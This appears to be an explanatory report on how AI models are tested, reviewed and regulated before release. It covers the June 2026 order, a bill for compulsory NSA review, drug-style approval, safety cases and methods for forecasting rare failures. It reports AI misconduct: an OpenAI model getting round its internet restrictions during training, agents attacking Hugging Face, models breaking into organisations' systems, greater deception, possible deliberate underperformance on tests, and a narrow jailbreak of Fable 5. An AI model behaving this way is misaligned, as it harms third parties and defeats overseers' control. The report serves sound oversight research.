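The model also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Comparing two models takes more trials than finding a fault in one. Kaur calculates that detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model. The same method gives about 340 for rates of 10% and 5%. OpenAI did not name the two evaluations or publish the rates.

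When models can recognise tests, a bad result is often more convincing than a good one. If a model tends to behave better under observation, its real behaviour will be at least as bad as what the testers saw. The Mythos 5 case suggests that this doesn't always hold, because a model may also take more risks when it treats a task as a simulation.

Mint reports that the new model was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. Persistence is useful in a coding assistant, but it was also one of the causes of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the model's greater usefulness against a greater risk of unauthorised actions.

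The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can find a fault and that the company will sometimes act on it, even at a commercial cost. It is weaker evidence about the models OpenAI did release, because the company sets its own standard and may have made it stricter after a summer of public incidents. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra, released less than four weeks earlier, would have passed the same review.

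A decision about release also cannot prevent harm during training. On 20 September, another OpenAI model got round the restrictions on its internet access during a training run and contacted a public chatbot. A monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, far sooner than in July, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving that release would not have prevented the incident.

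## Government review of AI models before release

No US federal law requires AI companies to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Government experts have tested some models before release, but only because the companies agreed. By May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. A presidential order in June added a second voluntary arrangement, and in November two members of Congress introduced a bill that would make reviews compulsory.

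### The order of 2 June

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order signed by President Trump, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable AI models. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before they release it to other trusted partners. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer can offer less time or none.

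The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models the framework covers. The decision depends on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The framework would therefore not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

The order is mainly a way to prepare defences. During the review, the developer and the government can choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and use it to strengthen their security. The order does not specify what happens if the reviewers find a danger. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or any other requirement for government permission.

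The administration had finalised the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but gave no details. As of 10 September, it still had not published the document. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the test results, or even say whether a company took part.

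OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive". Customers therefore know that a review took place, but not what the reviewers looked for or what they found. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. Those concerns do not apply to listing the dangers covered or saying whether the reviewers had finished.

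The reviewers' independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, were reporting informally to a White House office. This makes a test result less convincing if the White House had a reason to want it, such as a favourable result for a model it wanted released or an unfavourable one for a company it was in a dispute with. The report does not show that anyone changed a result.

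Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also signed a White House accord on AI. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA.

### A bill to make reviews compulsory

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, welcomed the June order as a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act.

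MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. They would do this before the model's first release and again after any substantial modification. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules.

| | June order | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have to take part? | No | Yes, if the model is covered |
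| Dangers | Advanced cyber capabilities | Serious cyber threats, and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Time for review | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 days |
| If reviewers find a danger | No stated consequence | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
| If time runs out | The developer can release the model | The developer can release the model |

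The bill went to two House committees. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, though Gottheimer has said he wants to pursue AI legislation in the next session.

### What a completed review would establish

An NSA review could be much better evidence about the risk of a model helping hackers than a company's own tests. The agency employs skilled attackers and knows methods that outsiders have never seen. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. If the NSA's experts tried hard to break into a well-defended system with a model's help and failed, it would be less likely that ordinary criminals could do it.

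Sixty days also limits the testing of an AI model less than it would limit a drug trial. Drug testers have to wait for heart disease to develop in patients, but model testers can run many copies at once. A thousand copies that each completed one task an hour would finish 1.44 million tasks in 60 days. If none produced a given harm, the rule of three would put its rate below 1 in 480,000, provided the tasks were independent and resembled real use. Tests of AI models often don't meet those conditions, especially when the model recognises that it is being tested. Running more copies also doesn't speed up experiments with people, such as measuring whether novices do better at laboratory work with a model's help.

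The review would leave out most of the harms described earlier. Flattery, bad medical advice and poor replies to suicidal users are not cyber threats or weapons, so a version of ChatGPT with all three faults could pass. The bill as reported also concentrates on what a model can do rather than its tendency to exceed its instructions, which was an important part of the attack on Hugging Face. The review would also miss models that a company never plans to release, such as the one behind most of that attack.

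Much would depend on what counts as a "substantial modification". OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and a company could likewise make ten small changes to a reviewed model, none of them substantial by itself. If the rules let the developer judge first whether a change is substantial, as the FDA lets medical device makers do, the NSA might not see the combined result. If every change required a new review, the NSA would soon have more versions than it could examine.

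### What release by default would mean

The bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline. American drug law had a similar default before 1962, but Frances Kelsey could restart her 60-day period by asking for more information. The NSA would have 60 days at most, with only one extension.

A model released because its reviewers ran out of time might be more dangerous than one that nobody had reviewed. Reviewers are likely to finish quickly when a model seems harmless and to run out of time when its results are worrying or hard to interpret. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that reviewers run out of time on half of the dangerous ones but only a tenth of the others. Developers would then release 50 dangerous and 90 harmless models without a completed review, so 36% of this group would be dangerous, compared with 10% of all the models.

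Suppose that a completed review catches 80% of dangerous models. Of the 820 models that passed, ten would be dangerous, or about 1.2%. A model released by default would be about 30 times as likely to be dangerous as one that had passed, but the developers of both could truthfully say that they had submitted their models for government review. These numbers are invented, but Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved close to its deadline had more safety problems later.

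There is still a case for a deadline, because without one an agency could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing, whether because it had too few staff or because officials disliked the company. The developer would have no decision to challenge in court. Congress could make approval by default less dangerous by requiring the NSA to publish which models had completed the review and which had reached the deadline without completing it. Buyers could then treat a missed deadline as a warning.

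### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government blocked a model in June 2026, ten days after an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both, which required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

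The order came after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

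Amazon's discovery did not contradict this result, because Amazon found only a narrow method of getting past the safeguards. Anthropic had said at the launch that people would probably find narrow methods, and that it hoped to make broad ones very hard to find. The phrase "thousands of hours of testing" was never a claim that nobody could get past the safeguards.

Anthropic also argued that the method gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of the flaws, and every model the company tried could do the same.

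Comparing Fable 5 with older models resembles the argument for 510(k) clearance of medical devices and has the same weakness. The comparison shows that Fable 5 added little danger in this respect, but not that the older models were safe. It is still a good objection to suspending Fable 5 alone, since an attacker could have used another model.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stops the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors use to detect repeated attempts. But the 99% figure applies only to the method Amazon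 reported, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop methods nobody has found yet.

The Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's opinion supported the original release as well as the return. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

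Lutnick's approval in June came after a dispute about people misusing the model. A month later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real organisations' systems during the company's own tests. This was a different fault, which could easily remain after engineers had fixed the safeguards against misuse. The approval therefore meant that officials were satisfied about the problem they had examined.

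The legal basis for the suspension is also uncertain. Export rules restrict the release of certain technology to foreigners, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether they cover access to a model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology. The essay replies that the government's letter named the models rather than particular answers, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access to technology is not a release.

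Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It still supports giving the government a legal power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. Ratings depend on how much ability a method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker has to do and how easily others could find it. The scale would be more useful than asking only whether anyone has bypassed the safeguards, but the companies drafting it also sell the models it would be used to assess.

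Drug law has a clearer procedure for such disputes. The health secretary normally has to offer a company a hearing before withdrawing a drug's approval. If the danger is imminent, the secretary can suspend approval immediately but must then offer a prompt hearing. The proposed FRONTIER Act would create a similar procedure for AI. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the government would have to justify an emergency restriction at a fast hearing if the developer asked for one, and the developer could then go to court. The act would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not use export controls for that purpose.

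The government has also limited a release without a formal ban. Gold reports that the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. A company that expects export controls if it refuses may not see such a request as voluntary.

### Should AI models need approval like drugs?

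In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues for drug-style regulation, in which developers should have to show that their most capable models are safe and regulators should be able to examine the evidence directly, both before and after release. A company that must show its product is safe before selling it has a strong reason to run the necessary tests. After release, as with Vioxx, the company has less reason to run them and regulators have less power to require them.

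Political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they discuss "approval regulation", in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results. They identify several ways frontier AI fits this system badly.

One difficulty with approving AI models is that the product is hard to define. A pill is the same in every pharmacy, but a model's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and safeguards, as OpenAI found when it tested its models with ChatGPT's software. A regulator would have to decide whether to approve the model, the chatbot or each customer's use. Responsibility is also divided, since one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third deploy it in a hospital.

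Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms AI models could cause. Merck knew which harm its RotaTeq trial had to look for, but nobody has a full list of harms for a model that can write software, give medical advice and operate other programs. A model can also harm people who never used it. A patient who takes a drug accepts some risk for a benefit, but Hugging Face had no such choice when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

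These difficulties are a stronger objection to a single approval that covers every use than to a review of a few named dangers, such as the review in the American AI Security Act. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, and think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of the problems.

The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that licensing would be too broad and would concentrate power. An agency that decides which general-purpose models people may use would affect medicine, education, research and journalism at once, while the FDA decides about one drug at a time. Officials could favour companies that supported the government, or demand changes unrelated to safety. The Fable 5 dispute makes this worry more credible, because the government stopped a widely used product in one day and, according to Anthropic, without explaining its concern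 in detail. The NSA might also have a conflict of interest, since the models' hacking skills, which it would have to judge, could be useful in its own work.

Even without a regulator, a company can abuse its own power by releasing a dangerous model. The choice of who decides on a release depends partly on accountability. A public agency that must give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court is easier to hold to account than a company's internal committee or a confidential government review.

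In another proposal, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration in May 2026 to deny government contracts to large developers whose models failed a security review. CNA reports that the rule would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. This would exempt small firms. But spending is only a rough guide to danger, and if training gets cheaper, a company below the thresholds could produce a dangerous model.

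### The cost of delay and the value of a stamp

People cannot benefit from a model while its release is delayed. When Anthropic suspended Mythos 5, the partners who were using it to find and fix flaws in important software had to stop, while attackers who had other tools could continue.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how good the review is. Suppose a month's delay costs the public $1 billion in benefits, and the review has an 80% chance of catching a danger and preventing all the harm. If 1% of models are dangerous, the delay is worthwhile only when a dangerous model would do more than $125 billion of damage. If 10% are dangerous, the threshold falls to $12.5 billion. A catastrophic cyberattack or an epidemic could plausibly do either amount of damage. A month's delay would be hard to justify for most small updates to a chatbot.

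If the review has only a 5% chance of catching the danger, the threshold for the 1% case rises to $2 trillion. A weak review takes as much time as a good one, and it may do harm if people trust the result too much. Suppose a review halves the rate at which a company's AI agents do serious damage, but reassured customers give the agents three times as much risky work. The total damage would rise by 50%.

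This danger is greater when the result is secret. The FDA publishes a drug's label, so doctors can see what the drug is for and which risks are known. Under the June framework, a customer may learn only that the government has seen a model. When Lutnick publicly stated that his department had approved Fable 5, he did not say which dangers the department had considered or how well the tests could detect them.

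### What approval would count for in court

A company whose model had passed a review might also use the result to defend itself when someone was hurt. Under an early version of California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, private bodies chosen by the state would have certified AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have encouraged developers to submit to outside checks, but victims could have found it harder to get compensation if a certifier missed a fault.

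Federal law could have a similar effect. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risks. In *Durnell*, the case about the weedkiller Roundup, the Supreme Court treated a jury's verdict as a state labelling requirement. Any law that limits states' powers over AI therefore needs to specify whether it also limits lawsuits.

The European Union gives approval limited weight in liability cases. Its new product liability directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person hurt by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can consider compliance with safety rules when deciding whether the product was defective, but compliance is not a general defence. A maker can escape liability if the defect resulted from obeying a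 legal requirement, but having passed a test is not enough for this defence.

The directive also has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. The maker has to prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered, either when the product went on the market or while it was still under the maker's control. The defence fails if anyone could have found the defect with the best knowledge available, even if the company or a government reviewer looked and found nothing.

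Under that test, OpenAI would probably have struggled to defend an update like the one it withdrew in April 2025, because its staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy and a suitable evaluation could have detected it. The reference to the maker's control also matters for chatbots, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it at any time. The company may therefore have to keep up with new discoveries for as long as it offers the model.

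An English case under the previous European directive suggests how narrow the defence can be. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions when no test could identify the infected bags. The judge ruled that the defence did not apply because the suppliers knew that some blood was infected, even though they could not tell which. EU courts do not have to follow the decision. If they followed it, an AI company that had warned of undiscovered ways round its safeguards could not rely on the defence just because nobody had found a particular one.

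The injured person would still have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Patients in 2001 could expect clean blood, but a court might decide that nobody can expect an AI model to resist every attempt to misuse it, particularly if its maker has publicly said not to expect this.

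## What evidence would justify confidence in a deployed AI system

A clean record alone is weak evidence that a product is safe, though companies usually cite one. A product that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. Engineers can claim more when they also have a reason to think the product has no dangerous fault, such as a simple design that they have checked thoroughly.

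*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much confidence the two kinds of evidence give together. The paper is about driverless cars, but the mathematics applies to any product that people use many times under steady conditions.

### Combining an argument with a clean record

Let P be the probability, judged before release, that the system lacks the dangerous fault. Without the fault, it never causes the harm. With the fault, each use has some unknown chance q of causing it, so a faulty system gets through n uses without harm with probability x = (1 − q)^n. After n clean uses, the chance of n more is

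[P + (1 − P)x²] / [P + (1 − P)x].

Because q is unknown, we use the value that gives the lowest probability. That value makes x = √P / (1 + √P), and the expression equals 2√P / (1 + √P). If P is 90%, x is about 0.49 and the chance of n more clean uses is 97.4%. Any other assumption about the fault gives a higher chance.

The result is so high because past use without harm and the prior argument each make up for the other's limits. A fault that often caused harm would probably have done so already, and one that very rarely caused harm would probably cause none in the next n uses either. The worst case is a fault in between, with about an even chance of having caused no harm so far, but the prior argument makes any such fault unlikely.

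This method is called conservative Bayesian inference. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) set out an early form of it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, here the single number P, and accept the most pessimistic conclusion that fits them. Simply picking a pessimistic starting assumption doesn't give the same protection. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that whether an assumption is conservative depends on the claim, the statistical model and the observed data.

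The table, based on figures from Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, gives the value of P needed for three levels of confidence that no harm will occur.

| Future use, compared with clean use so far | P needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as much | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |

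Much of the confidence needed to extend a system's use for a short time can come from its clean record. Someone who initially thought a fault was as likely as not can now be 95% confident that the system will run without failure for another one-fifth as much use. For 100 times as much use, the clean record adds almost nothing, and the confidence has to come from the argument made before release.

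### Where the 90% could come from

Confidence in a simple machine used in a controlled place could come from its design. Bishop and colleagues describe a safety monitor that uses a laser to detect a fixed obstacle and brakes if the vehicle is approaching it too fast. For a metro train or a factory crane, engineers might check such a monitor thoroughly enough to defend a high probability that it has no faults. Bishop and colleagues would not claim this for driverless cars on public roads, where dangerous situations are too varied for a simple monitor.

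A frontier model is an even harder case, because developers cannot list all the situations it will face. They can more realistically attach the 90% to a narrow claim about the equipment around the model, such as that an agent's computer has no internet connection. Even that claim needs checking, since Anthropic wrongly believed it was true of its own tests.

Prior confidence can also be badly wrong, even after expensive work. Bishop and colleagues note that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) add the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. One way to check an assessor's 90% prior confidence is to count how often earlier claims based on similar evidence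 proved right. If 3 of 20 proved wrong, 85% would be a better figure, and the 97.4% would fall to about 95.9%.

When nobody can credibly claim that a fault is absent, an assessor can still claim that the rate of harm is below some very low limit. In one example, developers are 80% confident that their test cars cause no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and they want 90% confidence that the test period will pass without one. A month without an accident in one car then justifies using three cars the next month, and another justifies nine the month after. If the nine cars also have no accidents that month, the fleet has 13 car-months of experience, which justifies 39 more, or about four months with nine cars.

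This version works only while the limit contributes little to the total risk. If the limit were one failure in 1,000 uses, the method would never predict a lower failure rate, even after a billion uses without a failure. To justify a lower prediction, developers would need other new evidence, such as more simulation or proofs about parts of the software.

### Updates, new uses and attackers

The calculation assumes that q stays the same. Bishop and colleagues say that for driverless cars sold to the public, this assumption would hold only for short periods between upgrades. They would let a company keep using its earlier record as evidence if it could show convincingly that an upgrade had not made the cars less safe. For ChatGPT in April 2025, it would have been in doubt whether the upgrade had made the product less safe.

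New conditions of use raise the same problem, but an old record can keep some of its value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Weather and traffic data suggest that dangerous situations make up 9% of the total in summer, compared with 14% in winter, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no riskier.

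After 200 summer situations without a failure, the method gives 84.4% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises this to 89.9%. In this example, the winter situations add as much confidence as about 120 more summer ones would. Further winter driving adds progressively less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether winter is a fair guide to summer. The equivalence depends on invented inputs, and the calculation covers only changes in surroundings; the researchers leave software updates to future work. Still, giving partial credit for a past record is more sensible than counting all of it or none of it, and this approach could also replace the yes-or-no judgement of "substantial equivalence" for medical devices.

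A year of ordinary use without known harm is poor evidence about what will happen next, because attackers can suddenly change the rate of harm. Ordinary users come across a fault by chance, but an attacker searches for it and can tell others, so the rate can jump within a day of someone publishing a method. To assess the risk of attacks, a company needs evidence from skilled people who have tried to break the system.

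One harmful event disproves the claim that the fault was absent. Bishop and colleagues think rejecting the claim is the right reaction early in a product's life, since a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car meant to have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres. Later this reaction is too strict, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have accidents. They had not yet worked out how to handle the period in between, when a company has seen some accidents but too few to estimate a rate.

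### Safety cases

A number such as 90% needs to be justified. In the nuclear industry and other fields, companies do this with a safety case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false even if all the evidence is accurate.

For Waymo, a claim might be that its cars stop for school buses in Austin at least as reliably as human drivers do. The evidence might be test drives, simulations and a period without citations. Two defeaters would be that this period may have included the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and that some violations may have gone unrecorded. Such gaps are easier to find in a written case than in a table of test scores.

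Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind, claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to do so, a model would need both the ability to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could and enough awareness of its own circumstances, called situational awareness, to know when to act. The evidence was that Gemini did poorly on tests meant to measure these abilities.

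Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report what they found missing:

- The case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
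- It did not specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards.
- It covered "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model, for what, or under what supervision. Google has about 185,000 employees.
- It gave no conditions under which the case would expire, although DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on.
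- It offered no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed in the tests.

The reviewers also disputed the inference from the tests to the claim. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm inside a company, and the reviewers replied by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

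These examples are good evidence that one bad change can get past normal controls. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because the people who made those mistakes weren't hiding anything, while a saboteur has to get a harmful change past colleagues who might spot it. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. But DeepMind's premise was about human oversight in general, and the CrowdStrike failure alone casts doubt on it.

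The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if Gemini lacked the abilities than if it had them. They found moderate support for the claim that it lacked them on these particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. They did not publish numbers, because the estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

It was unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on a release or meant it only as research, and the reviewers judged it by the stricter standard for a release. They also called it unusually explicit compared with what other companies publish. Outsiders could find these gaps only because DeepMind published its reasoning, so a company that published less would have looked better.

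Most safety cases support a decision to deploy a model, and a case made at that stage would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. To cover harm that occurs before deployment, a developer would have to make a case before starting a training run or a risky test. The claims would mostly concern the model's surroundings: that the sandbox will hold, that a monitor will detect it if the sandbox fails, and that someone will stop the run in time. In OpenAI's training incident of 20 September 2026, a monitor did detect the failure, but nobody stopped the run promptly.

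### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A safety case for a chatbot also needs an estimate of how often the model will misbehave once hundreds of millions of people use it. Counting failures in a few thousand tests cannot provide this. However, each test contains more information than a pass or fail, because a model's reply to the same prompt varies. A prompt that gets a refusal 999 times may get a harmful answer on the next attempt.

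Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use this variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the harmful behaviour, either by sampling many replies or, with less computation, by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they extrapolate from the top ten.

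The extrapolation relies on a regular pattern. If the highest elicitation probability is written as 10 to the power −s, then s shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts might elicit a harmful reply once in a million attempts (s = 6), and the most dangerous of 1,000 once in 10,000 (s = 4), so s has fallen by a third. If s keeps falling by a third, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts would succeed about once in 460 attempts (s ≈ 2.7), and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60 (s ≈ 1.8). A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts and seen no harmful reply would therefore have good reason to worry about a release to millions.

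The researchers tested the method on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, this fell to 72%, and the average error was about fiftyfold. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

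This method is useful as an early warning but would be a poor basis for a claim of safety. The forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, while a popular chatbot may handle billions of prompts. They also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers adapt. A developer also has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method would have given no warning of sycophancy to a company that was not measuring it.

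Later work needs fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often. They sample from that version, then weight each reply by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, it counts as one-thousandth of a reply. The researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful replies 95% of the time.

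Outsiders usually can't alter a company's model in this way. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. The program sends a batch of random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, makes new prompts like them, and repeats. If it keeps the top tenth three times, and a fifth of the final batch draws replies extreme enough to count as dangerous, the estimated probability that a random prompt draws such a reply is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

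The researchers tried it on ten models with public weights and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 prompts. But they measured only overly long and repetitive replies, which waste money and computing power but seldom injure anyone. A computer also builds the prompts from a mathematical map of word fragments, so they are unlike what people type. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are meant for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for estimating how often such replies will occur in real use.

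### Testing a new model on past conversations

A developer can estimate how a new model will behave in real use by testing it on real conversations. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Software then counts instances of misbehaviour in the replacements. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that this method generally predicted the behaviour of released models better than traditional tests did.

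The method avoids several weaknesses of handwritten tests. Testers don't have to guess what users will ask. The conversations are ordinary, so they contain fewer signs of a test for the model to detect. A conversation can already be hundreds of messages long when the new model takes over, so testers can check whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

The method also produces a forecast that someone can check. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried it on four models in its GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for each kind of misbehaviour before they could see any data from real use. This rules out choices made after seeing the results, like the 18-month split in the Vioxx data.

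A replayed conversation still differs from a real one because everything before the last reply is an exchange with an older model. If the new model would slowly lead a user into a delusion over 50 replies, replacing only the fiftieth may not reveal it. The method is also harder to apply to agents, whose next step depends on what their tools return, though the OpenAI researchers report promising results there.

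Replaying conversations can still miss very rare harms, as Eshra and colleagues point out. If 100,000 replayed conversations contain no case of some harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on its rate. With 800 million weekly users having one conversation each, that could still mean as many as 24,000 cases a week.

Private conversations are the best material for these tests, and only the company has them. To see whether outsiders could run similar tests, OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users had agreed to share, and had five of its models write new final replies. It graded the replies for 19 kinds of problem and compared the results with recent private data. Volunteers may leave out their most sensitive chats, and some of the WildChat conversations are years old. It might be better for an outside auditor to run the test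 on the company's own data and publish the forecast before release.

### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a company gives a product to a small group and widens access only if the evidence from that group is good. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the group uses the product and how much of any harm the monitoring would detect.

Say a company wants to rule out a serious harm that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations. Its monitoring detects half of such cases, and its 10,000 users each have three conversations a day, for a total of 30,000. With perfect monitoring, the company would need 300,000 conversations with no detected harm, by the rule of three. At 50% detection it needs 600,000, which takes 20 days. The table gives the length of the stage for other rates and other monitoring systems.

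| Rate to rule out | All cases detected | Half detected | One in ten detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 day | 2 days | 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 days | 20 days | 100 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 days | 200 days | 1,000 days |

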